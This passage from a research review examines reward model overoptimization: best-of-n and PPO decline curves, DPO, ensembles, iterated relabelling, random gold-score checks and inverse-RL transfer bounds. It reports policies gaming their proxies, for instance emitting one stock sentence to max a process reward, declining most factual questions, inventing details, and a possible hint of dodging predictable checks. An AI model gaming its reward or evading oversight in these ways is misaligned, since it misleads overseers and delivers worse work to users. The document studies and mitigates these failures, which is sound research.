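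Two findings support this reading. Independent normal noise can never make the gold score fall, so something else must cause the decline. β is also smaller for larger proxy reward models, which makes sense if larger models judge unfamiliar responses better.

The interpretation of α is less well supported. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and a straight line fitted them poorly under best-of-n, so there is no single slope to compare with α. In the reinforcement learning formula, setting d = 1 gives R = α, so α is the gain at a KL of one nat rather than a slope. Measuring KL in bits would leave the curve unchanged but make the new α a mixture of the old α and β, so α can't isolate one type of failure.

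β is also hard to interpret because several mechanisms produce the same hump. Two of them, discussed above, are heavy-tailed independent error, which is a regressional failure, and an agent's limited budget of steps. A third is a reversal among the top scores. In an experiment from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the proxy equalled the true reward for most of 60,000 responses to a single prompt, but among the top scorers the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Best-of-n then produced the same hump, although every response came from the base policy. When the reversal affects the top 5% of responses, a validator could easily see it after scoring a few thousand responses.

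If the gold score falls as n increases in best-of-n sampling, there must be prompts for which some of the base policy's responses with the highest proxy scores are worse, on average, than responses with slightly lower proxy scores. Drawing more samples only shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, so a larger n could not lower the gold score if the average gold score never fell as the proxy score rose. Extremal failure could cause this pattern, but so could heavy-tailed error or errors concentrated on bad responses.

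Even this doesn't follow for PPO, because training can change which kinds of response earn a given score. One could test for such a change by comparing the gold scores of responses from the base policy and the trained policy that have the same prompt and proxy score. If the trained policy's responses have lower gold scores, selection by score cannot be the whole explanation.

The hump itself is not inevitable. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every score, yet selecting by it never causes a decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* lists four possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods:

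- a steady rise
- a rise followed by a fall
- a fall followed by a rise
- a steady fall.

Its theorem rules out any further turns for every bounded true reward, but this is too general. Let u be a response's proxy score as a percentile between 0 and 1, and let its true reward be u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

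This rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and then climbs to 0.92 at n = 1,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward, as a function of the proxy score, changes direction at most once. Gao and colleagues' formulas have the same limitation, since neither can represent a second rise. Someone who fitted the best-of-n formula to the values from n = 1 to n = 26 would predict a continued decline just before the largest gains.

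### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the exact solution to KL-penalized training, in which the policy π reweights the base policy π₀ according to the reward r. With a penalty weight of w, solving that formula for the reward gives

r(y) = w · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

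The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore adjust the policy until this *implicit reward* fits the preference labels, without training a separate scorer.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump with this approach, even though no optimizer is searching for flaws in a fixed proxy. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. Their stand-in for true reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

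The final models' win rates rose and then fell as weaker penalties allowed more KL. Most individual runs with weak penalties followed the same pattern, peaking after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then getting worse as KL continued to grow. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest overoptimized less, and under IPO its win rate fell little or not at all.

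This result may differ from the weak effect of policy size in Gao and colleagues' experiment because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. Making it larger therefore improves both, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models overoptimize less.

The reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula with a free starting level, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. *RePO* (2025), which proposes another such method, reports that the logarithmic formula also fits win rates when d is the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses instead of a KL distance. The general hump shape carries over to these methods, but the fits give little reason to prefer one formula and even less to infer a mechanism from its coefficients.

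Rafailov and colleagues propose a mechanism specific to direct methods. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the training objective constrains only comparisons within that fraction. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the base policy. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and is lowest when the two are equal. A policy that gives A and B one half each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always answers C and splits the remaining probability equally between A and B.

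They also trained a small neural network on a single preference in an artificial environment of branching choices. Under all three methods, the probabilities of both responses in the training pair fell, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences not in the data.

For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in classifying preferences had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related across model sizes, but not among models of the same size.

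### Results on newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find the decline, though not with every reward model. *APLOT* (2025), which introduces a training method for reward models, tested proxies built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The proxies chose among responses from Qwen 2.5 models, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores. The gold score levelled off or fell beyond a KL of about 2 nats (roughly n = 19) for several existing methods, but rose throughout the range tested with the new method. The decline may have begun so early because the prompts came from outside the proxies' training distribution.

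*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing with a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and writes a verdict. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Smaller judges learned from its labels, either giving only a verdict or reasoning first. As the policy trained, these smaller judges compared pairs of its new stories, and DPO updated the policy on their verdicts. The gold model's verdicts on the resulting stories were converted to Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players.

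In one run, the policy and a reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the original judge, which had not yet learned from any gold labels, had reached 542 by then.

Under reasoning judges, larger policies also peaked sooner. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. This may not conflict with the findings of Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL instead of by steps. Under judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

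Weaker regularization helped in these experiments. With a verdict-only judge, the peak gold rating was 1,122 at the smallest penalty weight and under 400 at the largest. Those runs lasted only 260 steps, so the gold rating could have declined later.

Neither Raychev and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues provide a new test of how the 2022 coefficients change with reward-model size. Raychev and colleagues draw no quantitative conclusions from their surviving KL records because the records were smoothed and include negative values, which a true KL divergence can't have. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and best-of-n with n up to 8,192, but they modeled how the height of the peak depends on data and did not refit α and β.

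Raychev and colleagues' clearest result is that higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs of human-written stories more often than verdict-only judges did, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they trained policies with lower peak gold ratings. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The advantage of verdict-only judges may partly reflect the choice of gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only side in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

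## Does the decline persist with real outcomes, fresh labels and several reward models?

The gold model used by Raychev and colleagues may have favoured policies trained with judges of the same kind. A similar bias is possible in every gold-model experiment, because the gold model is itself a neural network and may share errors with the proxy.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the design by arguing that a small reward model imitating a large gold model resembles a large reward model imitating people, whose judgement is more complex still. This analogy captures the gap in complexity but not the difference between a network and a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real settings, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Nearly all earlier studies nevertheless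 used synthetic labels, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

Errors shared by the gold model and the proxy can hide a decline. Suppose both overrate a confident tone. As optimization makes answers more confident, both scores rise, even though people would notice the answers getting worse. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in dialogue and summarization. They scored trained policies with a large reward model fitted to the same human preferences as the proxies, and also with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2's judgments showed more decline at high KL than the large reward model's scores did.

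A gold model might also make the opposite error and give low scores to unfamiliar text that people would like. The decline would then exist only in the gold model's scores. To rule this out, researchers need outcomes that don't depend on a gold model.

### Outcomes measured directly

Human judgements showed the decline before anyone used gold models to study it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries and optimized policies against it to different degrees. As optimization increased, people liked the summaries better at first, then less. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences.

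This curve came from an early version of the reward model. A later version with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers nearly as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%), but the curve doesn't show how much optimization that version could have withstood. It does show that the decline is not just an artefact of gold models.

In a simulator, researchers can compute the true reward exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with deliberately flawed proxy rewards and varied the agents' capability through model size, training time, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, which a smooth curve fitted to weaker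 agents would not have predicted. Because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws, their results show that this decline is possible but not how often it occurs with rewards learned from people.

The largest fall in a recent study was on legal questions with known answers. *Better Call Reward* used a weighted sum of a response's citations, legal jargon and length as the proxy reward. As training raised the average proxy reward from about −0.5 to 1.7, accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

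Almost all of this decline happened because the model stopped answering, with the share of responses containing an answer in the required format falling from 90.0% to 10.9%. The proxy rewarded responses of up to about 308 words, but the software cut them off at 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, compared with 55.6% before training. The researchers have not yet tested whether a higher token limit would make the model answer more often.

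The study is also weak evidence about how agreement is lost, because the correlation between its handwritten proxy and correctness stayed near zero throughout training. The size of the fall depends on the scoring rule. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer, the average score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used *process reward models*, which are learned proxies that score each step of a mathematical solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with these scores as the only reward.

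With one proxy, a Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the other, a Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model detects the first wrong step in a solution, and this sentence has no wrong steps because it contains no mathematics.

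Both families of reward model had passed tests for weaknesses that still appeared when policies were trained against them. Rephrasing a solution without changing its mathematics moved the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Skywork models by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But when Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions from the policy trained against a smaller Skywork model, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. A direct search had also found no token strings that inflated the Qwen model's scores, yet ordinary reinforcement learning soon inflated those scores.

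The main weakness is that the policy could solve hardly any of these problems at the start. Accuracy had almost no room to fall, so the experiment shows reward rising without improving accuracy, rather than accuracy improving and then declining.

### When the average improves

An overall success rate can rise while agreement breaks down on one kind of case. *CriticHack* describes a robot learning to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The proxy, Robometer, uses camera images to estimate the probability that the robot carried out the instruction. The researchers measured the actual outcome from the drawer positions in the simulator, then ran the trained policies on a physical robot.

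| Reward used in training | Success in simulator | Wrong drawer in simulator | Success on robot | Wrong drawer on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Actual task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In the simulator, training on Robometer's learned reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on actual task completion increased success with little change in wrong-drawer failures, so the learned reward caused the increase in those failures.

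Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If that is no worse than any other failure, training helped. In the simulator, training did net harm if the penalty for each wrong drawer is more than about 0.94 of the value of a success. On the physical robot, the threshold was only about 0.42.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. This rate fell to 54%, close to chance, when the failure involved a wrong drawer, but was about 91% for other failures. The overall rate stayed high because wrong drawers made up only about 17% of failures.

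The starting policy's wrong-drawer failures already scored well above its average attempt. The researchers used this comparison to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble in a second task, stacking a cube on a block. After training, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had flagged, but not in the other two. They also reduced the problem by re-rendering each attempt with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original position, and having Robometer score the new images. On the drawer task, this raised success by 14.1 points in the simulator and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

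These results cover only two simple tasks, each with a decoy object that the researchers added. The size of the effect in the robot trials is also uncertain. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on task completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

Hidden losses of the same kind can occur in language models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies built on the same two model families, and measured quality as the average score from two gold models. Under a standard KL penalty, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak.

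Then they asked the trained policies 300 factual questions with known answers. A Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy answered 2% correctly, down from 35% before training. It gave no answer to 98% of the questions, and typically explained how to look the answer up. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time when asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, up from 83% and 95% before training.

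The gold models could detect the second fault, since they scored invented details well below honest uncertainty in the base policies' responses. But the evaluation prompts rarely included questions that could elicit this fault, so the average gold score did not reveal it. Including more of these questions would have exposed the problem, even with the same gold models.

### Several reward models

If some of a proxy's errors are accidents of its training run, several reward models should not all make them. Coste and colleagues therefore fitted five reward models to the same data. The only difference between them was the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways:

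- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple λ of the variance between scores.

Suppose the five models score one response at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0, and all score another at 2.4. The first has the higher average, 2.58, because of a single extreme score. Its lowest score is 1.8, and with λ = 0.5 the variance penalty reduces its average to 1.84. The second response still scores 2.4 under both of these cautious rules, so both choose it.

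In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, it did decline under the plain average. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.01, a twentieth of the weight required with a single reward model, and the penalty did not noticeably lower the gold score.

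An ensemble can't remove errors that its members share. If each member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the average of k members has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging more models can't reduce it by more than half. Taking the lowest of the five scores doesn't help if all five models overrate the same response.

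Shared pretraining is one source of shared errors. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new scoring layer, so reward models built from the same pretrained model start with the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and turning each into five reward models. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but their scores for optimized responses differed. More than half the time, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses highest out of 16. Reward models from the same run were more likely to give too high a score to each other's top-ranked responses.

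Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, responses chosen by these ensembles beat the base policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. When policies were trained with reinforcement learning, their scores from a larger reward model fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

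Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement between ensemble members is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between better and worse responses in the training data. Far from those data, all the members may extrapolate the same mistake, which leaves a cautious rule with no disagreement to penalize.

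Ensemble members from different model families can share errors too. Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen proxy and one from a Llama proxy. Language-model judges preferred its responses to the base policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used the Qwen proxy alone. Responses grew from a little over 200 tokens to 728. Both proxies tended to give longer responses higher scores, which may explain why combining them did not help. This result comes from only two training runs.

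### Fresh labels

Another way to postpone the decline is to stop before the proxy becomes unreliable, collect labels on the policy's new responses, and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this should help. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first part is the gain from covering the same distance in one round, so relabelling adds βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. Splitting that distance into four rounds adds 1.88, for a total of 3.24.

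The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It also relies on the formula's unrealistically steep start, which makes the predicted gain grow without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the result to fail beyond some number of rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy, even smaller reward models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, they had the gold model label pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on the labels, and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

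Relabelling helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the base policy kept positive gold scores even at high KL. Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results. Part of that advantage comes from more data, but using only the newest labels also greatly improved on the first round, so fresh labels help even when the amount of data stays the same.

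However, gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth round. In every round, the proxy and gold reward distributions also moved apart again at high KL, and the averages did not fully show this.

These results do not directly test the βd log k formula. The most reliable procedure restarted from the base policy in each round, so distances did not add up as the formula assumes. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. This does not contradict the formula, because the predicted benefit comes from dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues added more rounds of the same length. Adding rounds can repeat the overoptimization if each round goes past its peak.

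They also combined the two remedies by averaging the reward models from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters per reward model, this worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from pooling all labels.

In all these experiments, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. With human labels, more rounds would not remove errors that people keep making. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned to only appear to grasp a ball.

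### Random checks during training

Instead of relabelling between rounds, developers can check a few responses while training continues. Wang and colleagues tested this on a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy. They put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and checked each response with probability p. An unchecked response received its proxy score as its reward. A checked response received

gold score − F · max(0, proxy score − gold score − τ)

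The tolerance τ was the gap that only 10% of the base policy's responses exceeded, and F set the size of the fine for exceeding it. Wang and colleagues kept p · F equal to 1 in the main comparison, so rarer checks carried larger fines. A simple economic model of deterrence predicts that all such combinations work equally well.

Training now used the gold models, so their scores were no longer a neutral measure of success. Wang and colleagues instead relied mainly on two language models from another family to compare the final policy's responses with the base policy's on 300 prompts.

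| Responses checked | Fine F | Wins over base policy | Proxy gain without matching gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. Most of the improvement came from raising the share of responses checked from 2% to 5%, and the difference between 5% and 20% was smaller than the variation between runs. Using the gold score for every response, with no fines, gave 75.7%, so checking 20% achieved about half of the possible improvement.

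The row for 2% also shows why the independent judges mattered. Rare checks halved the unsupported part of the proxy gain as measured by the gold models, but the judges found almost no improvement in the responses.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal, because a rare, very large fine dominates the update in which it occurs. More frequent checks also bring more gold scores into training, which could have helped even without fines. The last row tests this at a 5% rate. The win rate was 68.0% without fines and 70.9% with them, so the fines seem to account for most of the benefit at that rate.

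They also tried checking only suspicious responses, those that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than a Llama proxy did. This raised the win rate to 73.1%, but the two proxies' scores diverged more as training went on, so they ended up checking 8.2% of responses instead of the intended 5%. Per check, this method was about as effective as random selection.

A policy could also learn to avoid checks that follow a predictable rule. Wang and colleagues found about 3.7% more responses just below the threshold for checking than a smooth distribution would contain, compared with 0.1% under random checks. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only a first hint of evasion.

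The policies in these experiments had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and both the gold models and the judges were neural networks. One of the gold models was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time in its developers' test. Where such a model is wrong, checking against it rewards the error, and checking more often would reinforce it.

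## Does a reward that predicts behaviour under modest changes stay right under strong optimization?

After the bridge closes, the reward inferred from the commuter's old routes correctly predicts her detour. This doesn't show that the reward captures what she cares about, or that a planner can safely maximize it. A wrong reward can also make correct predictions, and a reward that is right on the tested cases can be wrong on the cases an optimizer selects. The second problem is easier to quantify.

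### A flaw too rare for the test

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a language model's responses has a flaw that causes the reward model to rate it as excellent, and that the reward model scores all other responses correctly. A validation set of 500 random responses then has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no flawed ones. Even if it contains one, the reward model scores 99.8% of the set correctly.

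Best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever at least one of its n samples is flawed. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which rises from 1% at n = 10 to 63% at n = 1,000 and almost 100% at n = 10,000, while the validation result stays the same.

A general bound limits how fast this can happen. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y, π₀ the base policy and π the optimized policy. The average error under the optimized policy satisfies

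Σ π(y) · e(y) = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y)) · e(y) ≤ C · Σ π₀(y) · e(y)

where C is the largest value of the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Optimization can therefore multiply the validated error by at most C. Under best-of-n, no response becomes more than n times as likely as before, so C is at most n. With the flaw above, the bound at n = 10 is 10 × 0.1% = 1%, almost exactly the true figure. At n = 1,000 it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

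For ideal KL-penalized training with penalty weight β, C is at most exp(w/β), where w is the difference between the highest and lowest learned rewards. If w is 5 and β is 1, this bound is about 148. Halving β squares the bound, raising it to about 22,000.

The bound supports trusting a validated reward under mild optimization. Best-of-4, for example, can at most quadruple the average error. But the bound doesn't limit the error when the new policy does things the base policy never did, because C is then infinite. If a planner sends the commuter down a farm track she has never used, her past driving doesn't limit the error there.

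The bound also depends on how large the errors are, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes that a learned reward is close to the true one only on typical responses from the base policy. It notes that a small error rate on pairs of responses does not guarantee a small regret in average true reward. In the example, only about 0.2% of random pairs include a flawed response, whether the flaw is minor or disastrous.

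### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The best argument for the inference comes from inverse reinforcement learning. A reward that captured the commuter's reasons exactly would stay right on every map, however hard a planner optimized it. The argument depends on whether her behaviour can reveal such a reward.

Behaviour in one environment usually cannot identify the reward behind it. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Researchers often exclude this solution by assuming that the person giving the demonstrations (the expert) is *entropy-regularized*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but with some randomness. How often the expert chooses each action then shows how much better it is than the alternatives.

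Even then, we cannot use demonstrations to tell the true reward from one with potential shaping added. When a reward depends only on the state and action, the shaping bonuses cancel only under the transition probabilities used to compute them. If the bridge closes and those probabilities change, the bonuses may no longer cancel. The inferred reward can then favour a different route from the one she would choose.

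A learned reward can be ambiguous even when its training data include the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards to true reward values for an expert policy's moves in small grid environments. One learned reward picked up a spurious pattern. In a modified environment, an agent following it would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal and received a true return of zero.

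### Demonstrations in several environments

The ambiguity shrinks if we observe the same expert in environments with different *dynamics*, or transition probabilities. Each environment leaves some changes to the reward undetectable, but only changes that are undetectable in every environment remain possible. If adding a constant is the only change that two environments both leave undetectable, complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour in both identifies the reward up to a constant, which never affects which policy is best.

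With a finite number of demonstrations, this condition isn't enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the expert's actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 affects it very slightly. The expert therefore acts almost at random in both environments, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains this behaviour nearly perfectly.

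In a third environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can choose to stay or leave. A policy that fully optimizes the reversed reward leaves every time, so it spends only half its time in state 1, the least this environment allows. The reward had passed tests in two technically different environments, but the expert had no choice that mattered much in either one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure *how* different two environments are. They use an angle θ between the two sets of undetectable changes, leaving out the constants that all environments share. Suppose that the expert's behaviour in each environment is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. They prove that in any new environment, the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward loses at most

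ε = ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing θ from 60° to 6° makes this guarantee about 91 times weaker. They also tested the result in a grid where wind pushed one expert north and another east. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the recovered reward then worked better in a new environment with a south wind.

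They have a second theorem for a reward learned in a single environment, which is the closest of these results to the commuter's case. The loss in a new environment is at most

(2/η) · max(2ε̂/σ, D² · sin² θₘₐₓ)

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration and θₘₐₓ is the largest angle between the old and new environments. A small change in dynamics keeps θₘₐₓ small, so a reward that fits well should survive it. But the second term does not depend on how well the reward fits. More demonstrations on the old map cannot extend the guarantee to a very different one.

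Choosing environments carefully helps when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose an algorithm that first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly selects the one where the expert's behaviour should reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that the loss in the worst available environment eventually shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on how many environments are available.

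The bound has an extra term for environments outside the available set. This term covers parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones. More demonstrations cannot reduce it.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random environments, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst loss of true reward, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the training environments all differed from one another by similar amounts, while in the second, some were much more alike than others.

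| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing environments actively | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Infer a reward, taking environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy the expert's actions in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The first row is for a version without the initial cycle, which did slightly better than the full algorithm. Inferring a reward worked worse than copying the expert when there was only one training environment, and better only when the demonstrations came from several.

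Surprisingly, the algorithm often selected unsolvable mazes from a set of 100. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that she is indifferent between all the places she can reach.

### What the transfer theorems assume

The theorems rely on four main assumptions.

- *The model of the expert.* Both papers assume an entropy-regularized expert, and Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how random she is. If the expert is not optimal under this model, the bounds gain an error term that grows with her suboptimality.
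- *The reward class.* Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a bounded set of rewards. Villin and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- *Coverage.* Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. Villin and colleagues do not, but their bound includes the extra term for whatever the demonstrations leave undetermined.
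- *A shared state space.* All environments have the same finite set of states and actions. Only the dynamics differ.

When these assumptions hold, strong optimization need not be dangerous. Suppose the recovered reward is within a distance Δ of the true one, up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss of a policy with the same entropy regularization as the expert is then at most proportional to Δ².

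The true loss is also bounded for a planner with no randomness. The planner's policy has at least as high a learned return as the truly best policy. Its true loss therefore cannot exceed the amount by which the difference in return between those policies changes from one reward to the other. Since two occupancy measures are never more than √2 apart, the loss is at most √2 · Δ per step. With Δ = 0.01, this is about 0.014, however hard the planner optimizes.

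Getting Δ that small is the difficult part. For the usual form of entropy regularization, the factor connecting ε̂ to ε in the two-expert theorem includes exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest possible reward, H is 1/(1 − γ) and τ controls how random the expert's choices are. With R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this term alone is about 485 million. Halving τ raises it to about 2 × 10¹⁷, because a more decisive expert reveals less about the options she rejects. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case constants and that later work may improve them.

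Strong optimization is most likely to violate the assumptions of coverage and a shared state space. Closing a bridge changes how the commuter can move between familiar places, but a planner that controls speed and departure time to the second can create situations that never occurred during her year of driving. A model whose states are road segments cannot represent those situations.

Strong optimization also exposes what the reward class leaves out. A reward based on travel time, tolls and fuel can predict a driver's routes perfectly without any term for safety, because she never considers driving dangerously. The missing term begins to matter only when a planner considers dangerous driving. Errors in the model of the expert, by contrast, are present before any optimization, although optimization can make them more harmful.

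### Accurate rewards that fail when optimized

Real tasks have too many states for demonstrations to cover, so a neural network has to extrapolate. Tien and colleagues studied the consequences with the simulated robots described earlier. The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well but produced poor policies, partly because of causal Goodhart.

They also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores potential shaping and scale. This distance depends on which states and actions are used to calculate it. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the truth than rewards learned from noise-free preferences on the states and actions used to fit them, but further away on those the trained policies visited, so a validator with only the original data would have chosen the worse reward.

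Validation accuracy could mislead in the same way. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards trained on less data, which had 98.5% accuracy.

Another experiment removed information about the food from the feeding robot's observations. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could feed someone without this information. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward's input included the information, but only 4% when it did not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty as well and performance got worse.

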